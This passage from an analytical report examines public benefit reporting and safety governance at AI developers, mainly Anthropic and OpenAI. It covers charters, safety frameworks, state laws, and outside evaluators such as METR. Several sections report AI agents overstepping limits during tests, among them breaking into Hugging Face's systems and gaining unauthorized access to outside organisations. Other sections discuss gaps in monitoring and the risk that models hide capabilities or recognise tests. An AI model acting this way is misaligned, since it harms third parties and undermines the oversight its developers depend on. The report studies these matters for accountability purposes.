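Anthropic has published a benefit report, although Delaware law would have let it share the report only with stockholders. OpenAI's operating company, OpenAI Group PBC, promised in 2025 to report publicly at least once a year. Its first report seemed due in late October 2026, but a web search and a news search in early December did not find it.

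| | Anthropic | OpenAI Group PBC |
|---|---|---|
| PBC since | 2021 | October 2025 |
| Delaware law requires | A statement to stockholders at least every two years | The same, with the first due by about October 2027 |
| The company promised | A public report every year | A public report at least once a year |
| Where it made the promise | In the report itself | In an agreement with California's attorney general |
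| Published by early December 2026 | A 2026 report | None found |

### Anthropic's charter

Anthropic's charter commits it to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". The software developer and blogger Willison (2026) notes that the earliest version, from 2021, instead committed the company to the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". The current wording is harder to measure, because nobody can observe a long-term benefit within a year or two, but the word "responsibly" lets the company count caution, such as holding back a dangerous model, as part of its purpose.

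Because Anthropic has been a PBC since 2021, it should have sent its stockholders at least two statements by the end of 2025. None seems to be public, and the law doesn't require them to be. The web page that introduces Anthropic's 2026 *Public Benefit Report* explains the duty to balance stockholders' interests with the public's but doesn't mention the duty to report to stockholders, so it is unclear whether the report also serves as a Delaware statement, which would have to contain the statute's four items.

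### Five goals

Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) assesses the company against five goals, which it calls pillars. The goals describe how the world should be, so some progress toward them could happen without Anthropic.

| Goal | Pages | Progress that Anthropic might not have caused |
|---|---|---|
| The technical problems of AI safety are solved | 3 | A rival finds a better way to control its models |
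| Developers everywhere work safely, and the law backs this up | 3 | A legislature passes a bill it already favored |
| AI strengthens democracy and global stability | 2 | Governments improve their services with another company's AI |
| AI expands prosperity and human flourishing | 2 | The economy grows for other reasons |
| Everyone shares AI's benefits | 2 | Competition lowers prices |

These goals are much more ambitious than a count of water filters, but it is hard to tell how much credit Anthropic deserves for any change. In the foreword, the company's president, Daniela Amodei, accepts that Anthropic controls the outcome in only some areas and elsewhere depends on governments and other organizations. Anthropic could also unintentionally set a goal back, for example if its releases pushed rivals to shorten their safety tests, and a list of its own good work would not show this.

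The safety goal, which Anthropic explains as developing and deploying powerful AI "without severe, irreversible harms", bears directly on catastrophic risk. So a benefit report can at least include the subject. Half of the 12 pages of assessment deal with the two goals about safety. But none of the five goals has a number or a date. Readers can judge whether Anthropic is on track to meet them only from the measures it chooses to report under each goal, and only if it keeps the same measures in later years.

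Some goals also align closely with the company's commercial interests. Anthropic wants democracies to "hold the lead in AI", and since it is an American developer, it could count its own market success as progress. That doesn't make the goal wrong, but progress toward it is weak evidence that Anthropic has put the public ahead of its stockholders.

The foreword promises "concrete proof" and gives several figures. With help from Anthropic's model Claude, the World Health Organization's Africa office now writes its situation report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour, a task that used to take up to a day. This before-and-after comparison of the same task is better evidence than a count of users, but it measures time saved, not infections prevented. In Burkina Faso, dashboards built with Claude recorded over 6,000 women at prenatal visits, but only 1,762 who gave birth with a health worker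 present. Finding this gap could prove very valuable, but the team was still investigating it.

The largest figure in the foreword is the more than 33,000 serious security flaws that defenders used Claude to find in widely used software. A flaw remains dangerous until someone fixes it and users install the fix, so the number of flaws fixed would be a better measure of benefit. Adding an estimate of how much the same models help attackers would improve it further.

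### What the Long-Term Benefit Trust adds

The report's contents page lists a closing commentary from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic created to help keep the company to its mission, but no auditor's statement. When announcing that former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke had joined the Trust, Anthropic (2026) said the trustees are independent of its managers and investors and hold no equity in the company.

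The Trust has some advantages over an ordinary auditor. It appointed Bernanke itself, whereas French mission-led companies choose their own verifiers. It can also generally elect and remove a majority of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned share offering. Trustees who thought a report was misleading could therefore replace the directors responsible.

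However, the Trust's power to elect most of Anthropic's board also makes the trustees less like outsiders. Delaware law makes the board responsible for a PBC's objectives and standards, so the trustees are partly commenting on the work of people they chose. Unless the trustees had someone test the figures, their commentary gives only their opinion of the company's account and does not verify it.

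The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and that the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The prospectus does list AI safety among the areas of expertise the trustees are meant to have. Bernanke's expertise in economics should help the Trust judge claims about prosperity more than claims about whether a model is safe.

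Ordinary stockholders will have little power to demand a better report. After the offering, a special share will give the founders 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters put to stockholders. If other investors proposed a bylaw requiring an audit of every benefit report, the founders could block it.

### The planned share offering

Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus on June 1, 2026 (Anthropic, 2026) and filed a public version on October 26. According to its *Announcements* page, it began presenting the offering to investors on November 10. In mid-November it still planned to sell the shares that month.

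The cover of the prospectus states the company's public benefit and the directors' balancing duty. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that experts think the governance arrangements in the filing give the company wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. It also notes that the few listed PBCs, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are all much smaller.

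The Securities and Exchange Commission reviews prospectuses, but the cover of Anthropic's includes the standard warning that no regulator has judged its accuracy. Investors can still sue over important false statements in a prospectus, so Anthropic takes a greater legal risk by making a specific claim about its mission there than in a report it publishes voluntarily. Mowshowitz finds that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down what Anthropic would give up for safety. Legal caution or a wish to reassure investors could explain part of this.

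Listing on a stock exchange would also make it easier for a stockholder to sue over the company's public benefit, because the stockholder would need to own only $2 million of stock instead of 2 percent of the company.

Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test will come if the public benefit becomes costly. Benefit reports could help with this test by listing decisions that lost the company money, such as delayed releases and rejected contracts. Delaware law doesn't require such a list. Without one, a reader can't easily tell a company that sacrifices profit for its mission from one whose mission is profitable.

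### Shares pledged to a public benefit fund

Anthropic says that most of its work for its mission takes place inside the company. Its *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) gives safety research, biomedical research, and discounts on Claude for nonprofits and scientific institutions as examples. The company acknowledges that these activities also have commercial value. A discount may help a charity and also win Anthropic a long-term customer, and the amount of the discount doesn't show how much each of them benefits.

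In October 2026, Anthropic announced a separate Public Benefit Fund. If stockholders approve, the fund would receive 5 percent of the company's shares, and the board could add 2 percent each time the company's value rose by 50 percent above a set baseline. The fund might make large donations to charities or give money directly to particular groups, such as workers who lose out because of AI.

Five percent of Anthropic would be an enormous gift, but like Vita Coco's donations, it measures money put in. Future reports would need to show what the fund's spending achieved. Anthropic set the fund up as a wholly owned company rather than a charity because it wanted flexibility in how it gives. American charities generally have to file public tax returns listing their grants, but a wholly owned company doesn't, so what the public learns about the fund will depend largely on what Anthropic chooses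 to disclose.

### OpenAI's agreements with California and Delaware

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. That nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls OpenAI Group PBC. State attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI negotiated with the attorneys general of California and Delaware before it restructured in October 2025. The Delaware Attorney General's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI are "all of humanity". The public therefore has an official to represent it, unlike at an ordinary PBC.

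The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires OpenAI Group PBC to publish, at least once a year, "fully public reports" that demonstrate progress toward its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. Delaware's announcement omits this requirement from its list of eight commitments, but Delaware's formal statement includes it, according to the advocacy coalition Not For Private Gain (2026).

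OpenAI's promise is stricter than Delaware's statute about when and to whom the company must report, but looser about what the report must contain. The statute requires objectives, standards, facts and an assessment. The Grunin Center criticizes the promise for specifying no metrics, no method for choosing them and no external benchmark. The promise also requires OpenAI to demonstrate progress but doesn't mention setbacks. OpenAI must still give its stockholders the Delaware statement, so it could easily fill some of these gaps by publishing a version of that statement every year.

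California's agreement does not provide for an audit of the reports either. The attorney general can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, but only to review certain major changes, such as a change of control. The agreement also requires senior company officials to be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, so the attorney general may learn much more about OpenAI's progress than the public does.

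OpenAI could try to leave safety out of the reports by defining its mission narrowly. Gioino (2026) reports in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that the company removed "safely" from the statement when it restructured. But the agreement ties the PBC's mission to the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, and Delaware's attorney general describes that mission as including the safe development of AGI. A report that ignored safety would be hard to reconcile with that description.

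On safety and security issues, the agreement also bars the PBC's directors from considering stockholders' financial interests at all, which is stricter than the usual balancing duty. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) presents the concessions as a way to ensure that OpenAI prioritizes safety. Another Not For Private Gain update, from November 2025, called the outcome a substantial improvement on OpenAI's original plan, though still contrary to its charitable mission.

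### No annual report found

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain wrote that OpenAI had not yet published a report and was due to do so soon. The searches in early December were limited and could have missed a report with an unexpected title, but a report meant to be fully public shouldn't be hard to find.

A missing report in early December does not clearly break the agreement, because California set no due date. One year from the restructuring would be late October 2026. OpenAI could argue that "annually" means once per calendar year, or that it can't report on a financial year until that year ends. The agreement includes no penalty for a late report, though it sends disputes to a court in San Francisco.

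OpenAI has published other accounts of its work. In a statement about its plans, it says it wants to give everyone on Earth a "personal AGI" and to make advanced AI abundant, affordable and safe. As with some of Anthropic's goals, progress toward the first goal would look much like growth in the company's customer base. OpenAI also released a long technical report in August 2026 on the incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research published their own investigation. These documents on the incident may be more useful than many annual reports would be, but they cover a single incident after it had become public. A yearly report should also cover problems that nobody outside the company has heard of.

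### Eight topics the report could cover

Not For Private Gain, whose members include Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, considers OpenAI's restructuring a major loss for the public. Its September update lists eight topics that OpenAI's first report should cover. Several concern the Safety and Security Committee, the nonprofit board committee that oversees how OpenAI develops and releases its models.

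| Topic | What OpenAI could disclose |
|---|---|
| Which decisions count as "safety and security" | The wording of the contract that gives the committee its approval right |
| How the committee has used its powers | When and why it delayed a model or required safeguards |
| The committee's resources | Figures for its funding, staff and access to technology |
| How the committee learns of incidents | What managers told it, and what it did in response |
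| Directors who sit on both boards | Conflicts that arose, and how the directors resolved them |
| The promise to stop competing with a safer project that is close to AGI, and help it | Whether the promise still stands, and how OpenAI has prepared for it |
| A future share offering | Whether the nonprofit would keep its control afterwards |
| Which directors are independent | The board's test for independence, and who passes it |

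Most of these requests are for documents, dates and decisions that OpenAI already has and that an outsider could check, so they avoid the difficulty of measuring benefits to humanity. The request about resources would also produce figures that readers could compare from year to year.

But all eight topics are about how OpenAI governs itself, and they bear only indirectly on how dangerous its models are. A committee with clear powers and plenty of staff could still misjudge a model and approve its release. Good answers on all eight would be decent evidence that someone independent was looking at the risk, but weak evidence that the risk was low.

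The coalition also expects OpenAI to feature the nonprofit's grants prominently. In March 2026 the nonprofit said it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the next year, about 0.5 percent of its nearly $200 billion stake in OpenAI. Grants are easy to count and pleasant to read about, so they could fill much of a report that says little about oversight.

### What is known about the safety committee

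The committee has strong formal powers. California's agreement with OpenAI lets the committee stop a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits only on the nonprofit's board but can attend every meeting of the PBC's board.

The best public evidence of how the committee uses these powers comes from a lawsuit rather than a report. Testifying in May 2026 in Elon Musk's case against OpenAI, Kolter said that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, that its questions had delayed others, and that the company hadn't pushed back. This is encouraging because it suggests the committee doesn't approve everything. Without the reasons for the delays, though, we can't tell whether the committee is careful or the company often brings it models that aren't ready.

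The coalition Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone told the committee about problems that preceded the Hugging Face incident. According to the coalition, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity by the agents to a test on June 27, 2026, but advised that the test did not need to be stopped. The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and the company resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the investigation into the Hugging Face incident.

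The coalition also doubts that part-time directors can oversee such a company without their own staff, and it found no public sign that they have any. At the trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said the PBC "ensures safety". The coalition takes these remarks as a sign that OpenAI's leaders have forgotten the nonprofit's oversight role. It may be reading too much into them, because Taylor was answering a question about whether the nonprofit employed safety researchers.

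Outsiders can verify very little of this. Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI's compliance with 20 commitments and found the company plainly compliant with five. It could only presume compliance with eight more, often because the relevant facts weren't public. It found OpenAI potentially noncompliant with three and rated the other four as partly met, uncertain or not yet due.

The *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy website that marked the agreements' first anniversary, is harsher, concluding that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. Nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the PBC's board, which is a serious weakness because they would often be supervising themselves. The website's criticism of the latest appointment is less fair. It says OpenAI waited until the last minute to add a second director who serves only the nonprofit, the AI safety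 researcher Paul Christiano, but by its own account he joined about six weeks before the deadline.

### xAI and smaller developers

Elon Musk's company xAI incorporated in Nevada as a benefit corporation in 2023 and gave up the status in 2024. The change became widely known only in August 2025, more than a year later. xAI could have owed at most one or two annual reports while it had that status, so we can learn little about reporting from its case, but it shows how easily a developer can end its duty to report.

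OpenAI would find it harder to abandon its stated public benefit unnoticed, because the nonprofit must approve any change to the public benefit in the PBC's charter and give California's attorney general at least 21 days' notice before doing so.

Inflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab also formed as PBCs. The Grunin Center suspects that OpenAI attracted so much official attention because of its size and visibility, and that smaller companies that drift from their missions may escape it. If those companies report only to their stockholders, hardly anyone else will be able to tell whether they have drifted.

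### Comparing the companies

One published report and one missing report are too few to show whether the PBC form makes AI developers more open. Neither company's public reporting plan comes from the PBC statute. Anthropic chose to publish, and OpenAI made its promise to officials who had power over it because it began as a charity. An ordinary corporation could also have chosen to publish, and one owned by a charity might have had to make the same promise.

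Lévesque (2026) compares two PBCs, Anthropic and OpenAI, with Google, an ordinary for-profit corporation. The study, *Public Good or Private Gain?*, was written for the AI Now Institute, which is critical of the large AI companies. All three companies say they want to benefit humanity. Lévesque concludes that, despite their different structures, all three ultimately put money first when it conflicts with their mission.

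The Grunin Center describes a case that complicates this conclusion. In early 2026 the Pentagon offered Anthropic and OpenAI similar contracts that would have given the Pentagon wide discretion over how it used their models. Anthropic refused because it wanted protections against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government designated the company a supply chain risk. OpenAI signed, and says its contract has stronger safeguards than the one Anthropic was negotiating. Anthropic appears to have accepted a real loss for its principles. A skeptic could answer that the refusal was also good publicity, since Claude became the most downloaded AI app within days.

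Anthropic and OpenAI are both AI developers and public benefit corporations, but they made opposite choices about nearly the same contract. Each could describe its choice in a benefit report as service to humanity. Anthropic could cite the uses of AI it had refused to allow, and OpenAI could cite its charter's support for cooperation and broadly shared benefits. Either account would satisfy Delaware law, because each board sets its own objectives.

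## Whether self-chosen measures could cover catastrophic risk

An AI developer could report on how it manages catastrophic risk using measures it chose itself. Several such measures would be informative about how it manages the risk, but much less so about how large the risk is. No developer seems to have published a benefit report built around such measures, so the example below fills in Delaware's four items for an imaginary developer.

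### A specimen statement

Delaware requires a PBC's report to include objectives, standards, facts and an assessment. Suppose the board of a PBC that trains very capable models adopts the objective of developing, using and releasing them without causing or enabling mass deaths or a lasting loss of human control. A year without a disaster would be weak evidence of success, as the clean-years calculation showed, so the board also adopts six standards in January, and staff fill in the facts in December.

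| Standard | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Models that staff tested for dangerous capabilities before anyone used them inside the company | All | 7 of 8 |
| Safeguards that failed when outside testers attacked them | No failure left unfixed after 30 days | 3 of 12 failed, and 1 was still unfixed after 30 days |
| Serious incidents, and the longest time from discovery to public disclosure | Every incident public within 30 days | 4 incidents, the slowest after 74 days |
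| AI agents' activity inside the company that monitoring covered | 95 percent | 91 percent |
| Safety commitments past their deadline | None | 5 of 40 |
| Overall catastrophic risk, as rated by staff | No higher than "low" | "Low" |

The board still has to write its assessment. It could admit that the company missed five of its six targets and that its controls did not work as intended. Or it could write that the company kept catastrophic risk low, tested 88 percent of its models before internal use and had only five of its 40 safety commitments overdue. Both versions are accurate, and Delaware's statute doesn't favor the franker one. A reader would learn more from the facts than from the assessment, as long as the board can't replace the standards after seeing the results.

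### Five tests

For a measure to be useful, the board should fix its definition and target before the year begins. The measure should be able to show a bad year and should mean the same thing at other developers. An outsider should be able to check it, and the company should face some consequence if the figure is false.

| Measure | Fixed in advance? | Could show a bad year? | Same meaning elsewhere? | Can an outsider check it? | Consequences if false? |
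|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models tested before internal use | Yes, if the board defines "model" and "tested" | Yes | No | Only with internal records | Yes, if published |
| Safeguards that failed outside testing | Partly, since attacks change | Yes | No, because testers differ | Yes, if the testers can publish | Yes, if published |
| Serious incidents and time to disclosure | Yes, if the board defines "serious" | Yes | Only where a law defines the incidents | Partly, since victims may know | Yes, if published |
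| Agent activity monitored | Yes, if the board lists what counts | Yes | No | Only with internal records | Yes, if published |
| Overdue commitments | Yes, if the list and dates are public | Yes | No, because promises differ | Often | Yes, if published |
| Overall risk rating | Partly | Yes, but staff decide | No | Only the reasoning behind it | Rarely, because it is an opinion |

Comparability is the hardest requirement to meet. Suppose one company tests seven of its eight large models, and another tests 199 of its 200 variants of a single model. The first reports testing 88 percent of its models and the second 99.5 percent, although each has one model whose dangers nobody has examined.

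A developer could also improve most of these figures without becoming safer. It could call a new model an update, so that its own rules don't require new tests. It could hire less demanding testers, or make fewer commitments so that fewer become overdue.

The number of incidents a company reports depends on how thoroughly it searches. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Staff had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did in a test. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, staff found a fourth incident in transcripts that the search had missed. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then scanned about 481 million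 transcripts and found no other cases as severe. Because even an honest count can be too low, as the July one was, a company that publishes a count should also publish how many records it searched.

The fourth incident also shows why it matters when the disclosure clock starts. Anthropic published the incident on September 9, a few weeks after finding it but more than seven months after it happened in January. The specimen's board chose to start the clock at discovery, so a company that is slow to notice its incidents can still report a short delay.

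The monitoring figure has a similar weakness, because it depends on which activity the company counts. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI acknowledged its monitors of models' written reasoning "did not run on the evaluations" involved in the Hugging Face incident. A developer that counted only its engineers' everyday use of agents could report 100 percent coverage even if nobody monitored its riskiest tests.

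Outside testers can supply some of the figures. On August 4, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published a report on its cybersecurity tests of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions that went beyond the test and affected real people and organizations. The institute had given the model internet access, and the usual cybersecurity safeguards were off, so this rate does not describe ordinary use. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed in October. Because the institute had already published the figure, Anthropic could not have expected to omit it unnoticed.

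Most readers would turn to the overall rating first, but it does worst on the tests. It is the only one of the six measures that is a judgment about something that hasn't happened rather than a count of past events.

### How Anthropic rates its own risk

The real documents closest to the specimen are developers' safety frameworks and the reports written under them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers both released and unreleased models. Much of it deals with misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. Anthropic divides its case on misalignment into eight claims, one of which is that its models are unlikely to have strong capabilities they can conceal. The report also lists limitations, including that models may recognize when they are being tested more often than Anthropic believes.

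The report shows that a company's rating of itself can get worse. Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the 186 pages, Anthropic also retroactively worsened its rating for known chemical and biological weapons after finding a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters meant to catch dangerous requests. A benefit report that covered this risk would need to correct the previous year's rating as well as give a new one, as companies do when they find errors in their accounts.

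Anthropic also chose to disclose lapses that hardly anyone outside the company could have known about. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes several, including training directly on misaligned behavior during a production run and running unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. Most of the benefit reports described earlier contain far less bad news.

The report does less well on whether the measures were fixed in advance. Since its previous risk report, Anthropic had updated its thresholds for two of the dangers it tracks, the automation of AI research and development (R&D) and the creation of novel biological and chemical weapons. It discloses these changes, and there can be good reasons for them. The ai.rud.is review notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated R&D had saturated, meaning models scored too well for the tests to distinguish a capable model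 from a more capable one. Keeping those tests would have satisfied a rule about consistency, but readers would have learned almost nothing from the results.

But a company that changes a threshold as its models approach it invites suspicion, even if the change is sensible. It could reduce suspicion by reporting results against both the old and new thresholds for a year. Readers would also need to know how the company decides whether a model has reached the threshold, because experts may disagree. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

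### METR's review of the misalignment rating

METR had examined the misalignment rating a few weeks earlier. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) give their best guess that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July. They thought it was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

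Some invented numbers show why the reasons for a rating matter. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model would try to cause a catastrophe, a 0.1 percent chance that it would be capable of one, and a 50 percent chance that the safeguards would fail to stop it. The product is a risk of 0.005 percent. If the next model has a 50 percent chance of being capable, the risk rises to 2.5 percent, which is 500 times higher, even though the training and safeguards are no worse. If the first year's report gave only the rating "low", readers would have no warning of this increase.

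Jurkovic and colleagues worked from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic withheld from the public. Those examples led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even if every sentence in the public version was true, someone who read only that version would have had too much confidence in the monitoring. Redaction can mislead readers without any intent to deceive, since a company often has the most reason to keep the details of its weaknesses secret.

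Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They relied solely on the internal report and did not check its facts against Anthropic's systems. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review. It did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions while Anthropic reviewed the text. That is reassuring in this case, but readers would not learn of a review that a company had vetoed.

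Earlier reviews suggest that outside criticism changes what Anthropic writes. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts, and both organizations revised their documents as a result. In March, METR (2026) found the evidence in another Anthropic report generally clear but the reasoning weak in places, and Anthropic sent a revised version. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated R&D, and expected the company to update the public text. Unlike the plants in Gujarat, Anthropic volunteered for these checks, so the reviews can't show how a reluctant developer would respond.

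### OpenAI's two frameworks

Until 2026, a developer's safety framework was a voluntary promise. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect that January and requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. OpenAI already had one, the Preparedness Framework, which it last updated in April 2025. In May 2026 it published a second, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties.

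Not For Private Gain calls the binding document a narrower, weaker version of the voluntary one. The two documents support that description on some points but not on others.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary | Binding under SB 53 |
| Models | Those released and those used internally | Those released, and some used internally, but only for risks from getting around oversight |
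| Main risks | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Cyberattacks, weapons (including nuclear and radiological), harmful manipulation, loss of control |
| Scale of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
| A model reaches the highest danger level | OpenAI halts further development until it has specified adequate safeguards | No explicit duty to halt development, but no release while the remaining risk is above an acceptable level |
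| Outside testing | OpenAI will arrange it if it thinks a release warrants it and testers are available | OpenAI "may" seek outside input |

The coalition is right about internal use, which matters because the agents in the Hugging Face incident were in testing and at least one of the models was unreleased. The binding framework might therefore have applied only through its limited clause on internal models. The coalition is also right that the voluntary framework has a firmer rule about halting development. The binding framework lets OpenAI approve a model for continued development if the remaining risk is acceptable, which implies a check at that stage, but it doesn't state what happens if the risk is unacceptable.

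The coalition overstates the contrast on outside testing. "Will" is stronger than "may", but the Preparedness Framework still lets OpenAI decide whether a release needs the testing.

The binding framework covers more harms than the voluntary one, including much smaller disasters. It also covers loss of control and manipulation, which are not main categories in the voluntary framework. However, OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and sets out no risk tiers for it. It sets out tiers for loss of control, but says most of them may change substantially.

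OpenAI says that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond what the law requires. The company has arguably made itself legally answerable for more kinds of harm but fewer kinds of action.

Anthropic faces the same complaint. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz 2026), the critic Nathan Calvin, who also signed the coalition's update on OpenAI, says that Anthropic was the first company to write a weaker compliance framework alongside its main policy, and that the framework contains nothing binding about internal use. He also objects that in the latest version of the main policy, Anthropic dropped its commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally when it can't give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends both decisions as necessary for flexibility.

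Amodei may well be right that a company can't predict what it will need to do. But a withdrawn commitment can't become overdue, so the specimen's measure of overdue commitments would need a companion figure for commitments the company weakened or dropped during the year. OpenAI's binding framework helps here because it commits the company to publicly logging important changes, with reasons, within 30 days.

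### The missing risk tiers

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleges that OpenAI broke SB 53 at least three times in 2026 by failing to follow its own binding framework. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI had not assigned risk tiers to any major model since publishing the framework in May. Those models include the GPT-5.6 preview (June), GPT-5.6 (July) and GPT-6 Astra (September).

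OpenAI says it is confident that it complies with SB 53, and points to the assessments it publishes with each model. It says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach, and that the binding framework explains how its practices fit particular legal requirements.

The wording of the binding framework partly supports OpenAI. In it, OpenAI says it uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and will publish "details" of its assessments when it launches a model. It does not expressly promise to publish a tier for every model in every category. However, it also says it reviews the tiers for each category when deciding whether to accept a model's remaining risk. If staff did this for Astra, OpenAI has conclusions it could publish, but if they didn't, the Midas Project's case looks much stronger.

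Publishing a tier for cyberattacks should have been easy, because OpenAI had rated Astra "critical" under the Preparedness Framework, whose definition of that term closely matches the top tier in the binding framework. The missing tier for loss of control is more serious. According to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for that risk, so readers could not infer the tier from OpenAI's other rating. The Hugging Face incident had also just made loss of control prominent.

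Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Forlini that companies are free to choose their own rules and that SB 53 only makes them follow through. This gives companies a reason to write vague rules, just as consumer law gives them a reason to make vague public claims. A promise to publish "details" is harder to break than a promise to publish four tiers for every model, because a company can nearly always show that it published some details. The fines are also small for companies of this size, at up to $1 million per violation. Three violations would cost OpenAI at most $3 million.

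### What three state laws add

SB 53 contributes to self-reporting mainly by penalizing materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it. It exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty. The act would help most with the specimen's counts and least with its overall rating, because the rating is an opinion and the good-faith exception protects it further.

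The act also protects whistleblowers. Two of the specimen's measures can be checked only against internal records, and an employee who has seen those records may be the only person able to notice a false figure.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. SB 53 allows 15 days. Both deadlines are much shorter than the 30 days the imaginary board gave itself, but developers would report to the state, so they would still control when the public learned of many incidents. A legal definition of a critical incident also gives developers the same thing to count, which the specimen lacked. Each company would still define lesser incidents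 for itself, although these are more frequent and so more useful for spotting a trend.

Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). An auditor could compare the specimen's figures for tested models and monitored activity with the company's records, which readers of a benefit report can't do. How much the audits achieve will depend partly on who picks and pays the auditors, given what happened in Gujarat when plants picked and paid their own.

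A benefit report could build on these laws with little extra work. A developer that already has to keep a framework and report incidents to officials will have collected several of the facts in the specimen, and its board could adopt them as standards. But SB 53 lets each company choose its own tests and thresholds, so it does little to make results comparable across developers.

### Assessors inside the company

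Some developers have begun to let outsiders work inside the company. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so. On October 15 Anthropic announced that it had started giving six METR staff company hardware, desks, and nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team. Anthropic cannot veto the risk analysis they publish, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026).

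OpenAI followed in November, announcing agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

People in this position can check things that a reader of the public report can't, such as how many models there are, which activity the monitoring leaves out, and whether a bad figure from last year has disappeared. Their requests for material may also lead a developer to find problems, as when Anthropic discovered its fourth incident while gathering transcripts for METR.

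Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that ties like these would disqualify a financial auditor. He adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

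The strongest objection is that the evaluators lack authority. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. The ties are also a concern, though METR has published criticism of Anthropic's risk report, which is some evidence that it can still speak freely. The arrangement still has some value, because six people with access to internal records can catch a false count, even if they couldn't stop the company from releasing a model.

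Readers don't get the same access, however. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were aimed at confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what the missing evidence concerns, but have to trust METR about what it shows. The equivalent of the rechecks in Gujarat would be a review by another evaluator with the same access, chosen by someone other than the company.

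### The case for letting developers choose

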